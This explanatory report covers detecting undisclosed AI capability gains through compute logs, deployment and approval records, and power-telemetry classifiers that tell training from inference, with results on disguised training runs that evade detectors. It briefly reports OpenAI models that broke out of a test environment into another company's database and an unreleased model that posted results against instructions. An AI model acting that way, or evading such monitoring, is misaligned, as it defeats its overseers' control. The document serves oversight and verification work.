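# Detecting undisclosed AI capability gains from compute logs, deployment changes and approval records

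## What counts as an undisclosed capability gain, and which records could show it

AI developers use their strongest models before anyone else can. After training a large model, staff spend weeks or months testing it, training it to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run. Meanwhile, they use it inside the company, often for coding and for research on the next model. This use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release, is called *internal deployment*. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, more than a year before making it public. *Under the Radar* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside the leading companies were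 about two months ahead of the best public ones. This estimate is probably rough.

This work leaves traces in the developer's systems. Schedulers log which chips ran which job, permission systems log who can use which model, and managers sign approvals. Someone who reads these records might learn of an improvement to the developer's best system before the developer announces it.

### What the terms cover

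A *capability gain* is an increase in what a developer's best system can do, whether from training, more computation per answer, or better tools around the model. The gain is *undisclosed* when people at the developer know of it but have not yet told the public, or have not told a particular authority. A claim that a gain is undisclosed should therefore specify who has not been told. An *escalation* is a step up in the power or scope of a programme, or a series of such steps. It need not involve a capability gain. For example, a developer that opens an existing model to ten times as many staff has escalated, even if its best system has not improved.

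A new model that only staff can use is usually easy to classify. But Stix and colleagues point out that developers may discover what an internal model can do by using it rather than by testing it first. A gain may therefore exist for a while before anyone notices it, so nobody can be said to be withholding it during that time.

An old model that is given far more computation per answer is harder to classify. *Training* changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour; *inference* runs the finished model to produce output. A developer can spend more inference on a question by letting the model work for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the best attempt. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this can lift a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training computation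 would suggest. The added inference therefore counts as a capability gain, even if the public has been using the same model for a year.

The usual definition of internal deployment misses cases where a developer privately runs a publicly available model with extra tools or computation. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for systems available only to the organisation that built them, as do Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that does privileged work inside the developer, meaning work that shapes its research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the model too. This broader definition seems right here, because the undisclosed part is the model's setup rather than the model itself. "Release" is therefore best applied to the whole system, including its tools and computation budget, rather than to the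 model's name. Kwon and Casper note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly mentions extra tools and extra inference computation as changes that can oblige a developer to update its report.

A developer may also report a model to a regulator in confidence. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to regularly file summaries of the risks of internal use with a state office. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that an earlier draft would have made those filings public, and that companies fought it. A gain described in such a filing is disclosed only to California. But Kwon and Casper observe that the law requires a summary of risk assessments, not the evaluation results behind them, so a developer could perhaps file on time without telling the state what its new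 model can do.

### Chips, hours and FLOP

The unit for computation is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the standard sum for a job:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job uses. It is always below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

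Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. The job uses roughly 10^25 FLOP, or 7.2 million *chip-hours*, where one chip-hour is one chip assigned to a job for one hour. Chip-hours are easy to read off a log, but utilisation usually is not, and at 20% utilisation the same number of chip-hours would yield half the computation. Chip-hours still give an upper limit, which for this job is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the total at an unattainable 100% utilisation.

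The calculation applies equally to inference, so a large total may mean that the developer trained a new model or used an old one heavily.

### The three kinds of record

The specimens below are invented, and all three concern one imaginary model, b7.

A *compute log* records which chips ran which job, for how long and for whom. On a shared cluster a program called a scheduler hands out the machines and writes a line for every job. One widely used scheduler is Slurm, and the copy of its manual kept by LLNL, a US government laboratory, lists the fields that such a line can hold. A line might read:

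```
JobID 481207 | JobName b7_main | Account pretrain | NNodes 1250
Start 2026-03-02 09:14 | End 2026-04-01 09:14 | Elapsed 30-00:00:00 | State COMPLETED
```

This line exists to charge the right team for using shared machines and to identify which machine failed, not to help an inspector. If each machine has eight chips, the line describes the 7.2-million-chip-hour job above. But it does not give the number of chips per machine, the utilisation, or what the job computed, and the job's name is whatever the engineer typed. Access can also be limited. According to SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, ordinary users can by default see only their own jobs, while someone using the administrator's account can see everyone's.

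A *deployment record* shows which model version became available to whom, when, and with what permissions:

```
2026-04-09 16:02 | model b7-rc2 | group research-all (1,900 users)
before: b7-team (40 users), chat only
added: run code, write to internal repository, start training jobs
```

The permission system writes the entry when an engineer makes the change. Engineers keep these entries so they can undo a change that breaks something, and security staff keep them to know who had access to what. This entry shows an escalation, from 40 users to 1,900. It quite possibly shows a capability gain too, since a model that can run code and start training jobs can do things that the same model cannot do in a chat window. The version label is the entry's main weakness. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that developers continually fine-tune and split into variants, with no release date to force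 a new version number, so the model labelled "b7-rc2" in June may differ from the one that had that label in April.

An *approval record* shows who authorised a training run, an internal use or a release, on what evidence, and when:

```
2026-04-09 15:40 | b7-rc2 approved for all research staff
Evidence: 24-hour alignment check passed; coding score 71 (previous best 58)
Condition: review in 14 days | Signed: head of research, head of safety
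```

A person writes the approval record, partly because the developer's safety policy or a law requires the decision, and partly because a signature establishes who is accountable for it. The 24-hour check is based on a real case. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) before wide internal use. This was weeks before the public heard of the model.

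A reader can learn more from the three kinds of record together than from each one separately. In the example, the run ends on 1 April, two managers sign on 9 April, and access widens 22 minutes later. If access had widened on 3 April instead, a reader could tell that the approval came afterwards only by comparing the deployment record with the approval record.

### Who could read them

The public can't read any of this. Kwon and Casper contrast internal use with a product on the market, which generates user reports, outside research and press coverage whether or not the company wants them. Internal use generates none of these, so outsiders learn only what the developer decides to publish.

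A cloud provider that rents out chips has allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics for each customer, but no approval records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers add up this data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main limit is that one provider's data leave out chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere.

A hired reviewer reads what the contract allows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance:

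- At the lowest, a reviewer spends a few weeks querying a model and takes the company's statements largely at face value.
- At the next, over months, the reviewer sees compute allocation records, samples of training logs, release checklists and records of decisions. This is enough to catch sloppiness. It would not catch an undisclosed training run, because the reviewer still assumes that the samples are representative.
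- Only at the third level, with years of continuous access and a full account of computation, do the authors expect a reviewer to find major hidden runs.
- The fourth adds tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself and unannounced visits, to catch small hidden runs and deliberate deception.

In January 2026, they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. For comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their best internal models and to non-public information about how they used those models. Any of the four companies could withdraw any time before clearing its information for publication, and the report would not mention the withdrawal.

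A regulator has legal powers but may not know where to use them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which an authority must know that a model within its remit exists before it can demand documents about it, but the developer holds that knowledge when the model is purely internal.

The last reader is an inspector who assumes that the operator may lie, as under a treaty between rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes *compute accounting* for this case. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector checks it, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The register omits undeclared chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds searches for hidden clusters and whistleblower programmes.

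### Three questions for any record

Whoever the reader is, the same three questions apply to every record: is it complete, is it true, and does it bear on capability?

Records are complete if they leave out nothing relevant. An obvious gap is chips in another data centre that the records don't cover. A less obvious gap can arise when the developer decides which changes are big enough to record, because many small changes, each below the threshold, can add up to a much stronger system without any entry.

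A log entry is true if it matches what happened. Tamper-evident logging helps detect later edits, but it can't detect an entry that was false from the start, such as a training job that an engineer labelled "maintenance".

People most easily skip the question of whether a record bears on capability. "COMPLETED" in the scheduler line means that the job ended without an error, but the model may still perform poorly. The jump from 58 to 71 in the sign-off bears on capability directly, but the people who ran that test may well have wanted the model approved. In general, records that machines write automatically seem harder to distort but provide only indirect evidence of capability, while records that people write provide more direct evidence but depend on the writers' candour. A convincing finding would probably need both kinds of record.

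### The case for disclosure and the case for secrecy

The argument for telling somebody about a capability gain early is that a model can cause harm before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, lists three ways this could happen: a thief takes the model, an employee misuses it, or the model pursues aims of its own while it has access to the company's systems. A safety test just before release comes too late for all of these. Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 illustrate the risk. In one, models without their usual safeguards broke out of a test environment and into the database of another company, Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model posted benchmark results publicly against instructions. Transformer notes that the public never had access to the models in either case, and that OpenAI disclosed the second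 incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

A stronger version of the argument is that the riskiest uses may never involve a release. A model that does the work of AI researchers could be worth more to its developer as a private advantage than as a product that rivals can also buy. Stix and colleagues make this argument, as does AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). It rests on incentives and has little evidence behind it so far, since the cases that Stix and colleagues could collect are mostly delayed releases. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence, which says it plans to build only one product, a safe superintelligence. It has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says that the US government has no visibility into its work.

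Developers have real reasons for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues grant that publishing how a company divides its chips could alert competitors to a new training run long before release, and that news of a shift towards internal use could push them to speed up. Publishing details of safeguards helps attackers. METR concedes that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection against theft. Less obviously, a company that must publish whatever it finds about its own practices has a reason not to look very hard.

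Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a general summary and sharing the sensitive detail confidentially with regulators and trusted reviewers. This addresses the worry about competitors fairly well but does much less to ensure honesty. They admit that outsiders can hardly verify such reports, but reply that developers have little incentive to mislead, since a false written claim could embarrass them later. That argument holds only if someone can eventually compare the claim with the logs.

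The proposals also differ on when companies must report. Charnock and colleagues want a report at every significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The America First Policy Institute would start the reporting duty as soon as any model, at any stage of development, matches or beats the company's best on a classified government benchmark. The difference matters because, if internal models really are about two months ahead of public ones, a model could go from first internal use to public launch between two quarterly reports.

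## How far a compute total predicts capability

A compute log records chips and hours, so a reader has to infer capability in three steps. The first is to calculate total FLOP from the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the time they ran. The second is to infer what model that FLOP and the training method would produce. The third is to infer what that model can do, given how the developer runs it. The first step is fairly reliable, and most of the difficulty is in the other two.

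### From chips to FLOP

Suppose a log shows a single job on 100,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the job runs at 40% utilisation:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP

This would be a very large run, though not a record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

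Someone with the compute log can estimate a training run's total much more precisely than someone without it. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had to guess the inputs, partly from satellite images of a data centre, and settled on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, those ranges give a total between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, with the high end almost five times the low end. A log would give the exact number of chips and days, but utilisation would still be uncertain, perhaps by a factor of two.

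Estimating a training run's compute from logs requires all the entries for that run and only those entries. OpenAI's chief system architect, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*, said that no single cluster had enough chips for that model, so the company trained it across several. One site's log would have shown only part of the run. Counting all of the company's compute as a training run would overstate the run's size. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or to serving users.

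### From FLOP to a model

A rule of thumb connects the FLOP of a training run to the model that comes out of it:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimate of six operations per parameter per token applies to *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

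Dividing 10^26 by 6 gives about 1.7 × 10^25 for parameters times tokens. That could be a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, or 200 billion parameters and 83 trillion tokens. The log gives no way to choose between them, and the choice matters. The smaller model costs about a fifth as much to run per token, so a developer could have five times as many copies doing research on the same chips. The two would probably differ in quality as well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from a standard scaling law in which the model's prediction error L depends on parameters N and tokens D separately:

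L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid on that text, and researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to data. Two runs with the same N × D can therefore have different errors. A model's size is even less certain if it uses only some of its parameters on each token, because the rule counts only those parameters.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%. But efficiency varied widely, even among models from the same developer and after allowing for release date. A model at the 10th percentile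 of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to reach the same score. Under the paper's equation, two such models trained with equal compute could score, for example, 35% and 65%.

Some published comparisons of compute and capability are also partly circular. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Such an estimate is fine for a list of large models, but it isn't evidence that compute predicts scores.

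### The same total a year later

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of it may come from better data. A run's *effective compute* is its FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date.

The most cited estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that training methods become about 3 times as compute-efficient each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates this as a halving, every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, of the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6 times a year. By these estimates, repeating the example's 10^26 FLOP run with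 next year's methods would be equivalent to using 3 × 10^26 or 6 × 10^26 FLOP with this year's methods.

Someone watching logs may find it more useful to ask how small a training run could match this year's model. The highest estimates of how quickly that size shrinks come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk.

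| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Compute to match the 10^26 FLOP model a year later | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 days |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 days |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 45 hours |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted mean | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 12 hours |

The published estimates disagree even more than this table shows. With their error bars included, they range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, according to an Epoch AI article. Its author guesses 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

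The derivation of the 6 shows why. Ho and colleagues combine scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability number C for each model, and assume that it depends on training compute F like this:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the methods are. Estimating k required families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at several sizes. There was enough data for three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the first two families give 5 and 4 times a year, while the third gives 20, and allowing for uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1 and 50. The estimate of 6 therefore depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

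MIRI's numbers are higher partly because they measure how quickly a follower can catch up with a capability level that somebody has already reached. The post takes the models that reached each level with the least compute so far, and tracks how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. This rate seems right for judging whether a modest cluster could reproduce last year's best model, but it is a worse guide to whether a developer has just built something better than any earlier model.

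A single yearly multiplier may also not make sense. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without various innovations. Most of these helped a little, and by about the same factor at every size. But moving from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one, and the saving kept growing with compute. If this holds generally, applying a multiplier from large runs to small ones overstates what a small cluster can do. It may not, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23, as Epoch AI notes.

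Algorithmic progress is a continuing problem for laws that set thresholds in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer could wait a year, train an equivalent model with a third of that compute, and stay below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would have to keep lowering such thresholds, and that dangerous training could eventually fit on clusters nobody monitors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor more compute over time or monitor a wide range of it from the start.

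### Gains that need no larger training run

Everything so far assumes that a better model comes from a pre-training run that someone could find in the log. Often it doesn't. Epoch AI, in an essay written together with Google DeepMind staff, raises three objections to policies that rely on counting training FLOP:

- A FLOP spent on one kind of training can add much more capability than a FLOP spent on another.
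- Developers use compute in ways that affect a model but that the usual count leaves out.
- What people can do with a finished model depends on the tools and the computation they give it.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use "non-model gains" for improvements that don't depend on a better base model. They divide these into inference gain (more computation per answer), systems gain (tools and other software around the model) and asset gain (access to restricted data, expertise or equipment). They argue that safety rules mostly rely on testing a model before release, as if its abilities were settled by then, whereas these gains arrive afterwards, cost little compared with pre-training, and are hard for the developer to foresee. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which is subject to such rules. Their main concern is what outsiders will do with a released model, but a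 developer can make the same improvements in private, probably with more chips and a better understanding of the model.

*Reinforcement learning*, which lets a model attempt tasks and rewards it for success, does appear as a training job, but the job can be small. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, probably starting from GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer. In the worked example, a tenth would be three days on the same chips, and someone watching for another 30-day run would miss it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics contest after reinforcement learning that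 used about a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute.

In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", so compute that contributed to the student's capability is logged under another job. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and used 3% of the compute that the teacher's training took. Someone who checks only the student's run will see implausibly little compute for what the model can do. A similar problem arises when one model writes training text for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such text took about 25% of the pre-training budget, and in a log that work would look like ordinary inference. The EU's AI Act counts this computation towards its threshold, but President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not.

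More computation per answer can improve results without further training. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scores OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 43 on a general index at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with 4 billion parameters that matched a much stronger OpenAI model by generating many attempts and combining them. A compute log would record the extra inference, but more customers could produce the same increase. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could watch for unusual surges, but doubt that dangerous uses will need enough inference to stand out.

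Capability gains from tools and *scaffolds*, the software that breaks a task into steps and feeds results back to the model, may barely show up in a compute log. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. Deployment records are a better place to look for these gains, because somebody has to give the model permission to run code.

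The effect of restricted data and expertise is even harder to estimate. A government might connect a model to classified weapons research or to a list of unpublished software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data helped as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. They add that the effect of such assets is very hard to estimate because they are secret.

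### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a better model coming from a smaller training run. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

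Reinforcement learning is again the explanation. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for *post-training*, the refinement that follows it. Then they learned to scale up post-training for reasoning, which let them cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get similar results with $20 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data. In principle, OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were pulling ahead in coding.

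GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than its predecessor, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch's comparison of the two covers only the final runs. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Someone with OpenAI's 2025 job records could therefore have mistaken the smaller final run for a slowdown. The fleet's total compute is a poor measure of any one training run, but it would have given better warning in this case.

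OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text, fit this account. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show hardly any improvement in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5.

Epoch expected the exception to be brief and predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that developers could raise post-training compute quickly only because it started from so little, and that once it made up much of the total, raising it further would require larger training runs. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis, so outsiders can't easily check the prediction.

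### What a log can rule in and rule out

The reply to these objections is that most of the gains that take little compute build on a model that took a lot to train. o1 needed something like GPT-4o to start from, and a student model needs a teacher model. Goemans and colleagues concede that the best-known gains from systems built around models, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that as ordinary models improve, more people can do dangerous things with them, even if the frontier doesn't move. This matters a great deal for misuse, but less for finding out whether a leading developer has moved ahead of everyone else.

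Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, far more than its share across all models. Training compute for the top models in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Growth in compute alone was enough to explain the whole rise in the best score. Away from the frontier, methods mattered much more, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score fell about fiftyfold. However, the data stop in March 2025, five months before GPT-5, and the best model in them is GPT-4.5. The same analysis today might well give compute a smaller share.

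A single job of 10^26 FLOP is good evidence that a developer is trying to build a leading model, but not that it has succeeded. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster. Despite its objections, Epoch AI would still use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, because developers allocate it roughly in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and it can be compared between companies.

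Logs can rule out a training run only if they cover all the developer's chips. Suppose they do, and that the chips could have done at most 10^24 FLOP in the past three months, even at 100% utilisation. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, training from scratch a match for a model that took 10^26 FLOP a year earlier needs 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is clearly out of reach. At 60-fold it needs 1.7 × 10^24, which is still out of reach, but not by much. At 300-fold, the top of the published range, it needs only 3.3 × 10^23, and the developer could have done it three times over. The hundredfold gap in this example is therefore too small for an inspector who wants to be confident across the whole published range. That inspector needs a gap of more than 300-fold, and a larger one if the comparison model is more than a year old.

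No margin of error makes a compute total a reliable predictor of capability when the developer already has a strong model. The developer could use 10^24 FLOP for a round of reinforcement learning or a great deal of extra inference, and would need hardly any of it for a new scaffold.

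## Experiments that tell training from other computing by power and chip readings

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, so someone who doubts the job name in a compute log can check it against *telemetry* (automatic readings from running machines, such as power draw, temperature and memory use). Researchers call this *workload classification*. Its two main measures are the *detection rate* (the share of real cases a test flags) and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of innocent cases it flags).

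In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Several researchers have since measured false-alarm rates, using readings from inside the chip, from its power cable, and from a simulated meter for a whole data centre.

### Why training leaves a trace

Developers train large models on thousands of chips that repeat the same cycle in step. Each chip processes its own batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange results, and none can start the next batch until the slowest has finished. Chips draw much more power when calculating than when exchanging results or waiting, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each cycle, often about once a second.

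These swings are large. According to *EasyRider* (2026), big clusters can shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would swing by about 67 megawatts. Most work describes a dip in power when the chips exchange results, while *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike, but the rhythm is the same in both cases.

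Inference has no such shared cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that users' requests arrive at irregular times and that the serving software adds and removes requests at every step. The amount of work keeps changing, so the power draw fluctuates irregularly.

Training can be recognized from power use even on a single chip, which doesn't wait to exchange data with other chips. After each batch, the chip writes the changed parameters back to memory. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle and the power briefly dips. Inference doesn't include this step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip distinguished training more clearly than anything else.

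How hard a chip is working is a much poorer guide to whether it is training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 ways of running models without training them. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Detectors therefore rely mainly on how the readings change over time.

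### Counters inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from nine counters that Nvidia builds into its chips, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, from a laptop card to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

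Their detector cuts the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 quantities for each, such as how regularly the power rises and falls. A *random forest*, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then sorts the windows into training and everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs that were not used to fit it. When the researchers fitted it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99% whichever model they left out.

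The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and refitted the detector with examples of them. A detector fitted only on ordinary jobs caught between none and all of the disguised runs, depending on the disguise, while a refitted detector caught every disguise it had examples of. An inspector would probably care most about disguises nobody has seen before, against which accuracy averaged 95%. It was only 43–87% for the hardest jobs, which the researchers designed with full knowledge of how the detector worked.

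All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider monitoring a customer can be fairly confident that they are, since the customer doesn't control the machine. But a developer that owns its chips also controls the software that reads the counters, so it could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that an inspector would need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software, and they leave open whether anyone can build the hardware.

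### A probe on the power cable

An inspector with their own instrument doesn't have to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cable that powers a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had no examples of. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time. The detector was still about 95% accurate with 1/256 as many readings per second.

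Disguise again lowered detection, and it also slowed training. The researchers added 680 recordings of disguised training. When the detector had no examples of the hardest disguise, it missed 12–52% of those recordings, depending on the model. Adding a test for the dip described above brought detection back to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%. With the same slowdown, a 30-day run would take 42–98 days on the same chips.

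The 97% may not hold for other kinds of inference, even on the same type of chip. A language model first reads the user's prompt and then writes its answer, and these two phases load the chip very differently. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained only prompt-reading. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested both published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on new H200 recordings. The version fitted with examples of disguise classified all the prompt-reading as training. The other version made this mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed all instances of one kind of concealed training. An inspector could not have predicted from the detectors themselves which result each would give.

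Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The inspector records the operator's declared work, and the detector flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms in that half hour, but that is too short a test to rule out a rate of about six an hour on a busy chip.

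The method also depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. Kimpson tested this by leaving some of the declared work out of them. In one configuration, the detector was in alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. In another, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would probably take its silence as good news. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control how the recordings are made, spread them over several days, and regularly run training jobs of their own to check that the detector still works.

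### A meter for the whole facility

A large data centre might have 100,000 chips, and an inspector is unlikely to get a probe onto each of them. A single meter on the facility's power supply would be far more practical, but it measures everything on the site at once and misses rapid changes. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that power supplies hold their input steady for a moment when a chip's demand changes, so changes in the facility's power draw take at least about a twentieth of a second. The training cycle, which repeats roughly once a second, is slow enough not to be smoothed out.

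Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. They took their model of training power from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), by Ko and Zhu, and built the model of inference themselves. In the simulation, one job uses 90% of the computing power and several small training jobs share the rest. The detector must use five minutes of readings to tell whether the main job is training or inference.

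The length of the training cycle varies, which makes training harder to tell from other computing. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A standard test for a regular cycle caught 98% of runs with a steady frequency, but only 23% of runs whose frequency drifted moderately.

The researchers solved this with a method developed for sonar, where operators need to follow the hum of a ship's engine as it changes speed. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For every frame, it measures how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to get the highest possible score:

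score = (total strength of the chosen frequencies − total steps moved between frames) ÷ number of frames

The strength of a frequency is the logarithm of how far it stands out from the others in the same frame, and moving to a neighbouring frequency counts as one step. Training scores highly because its strongest frequency changes little from one frame to the next. Inference also produces strong swings, but at a different frequency each time, so a path that follows them loses most of the score it gains by jumping between frequencies.

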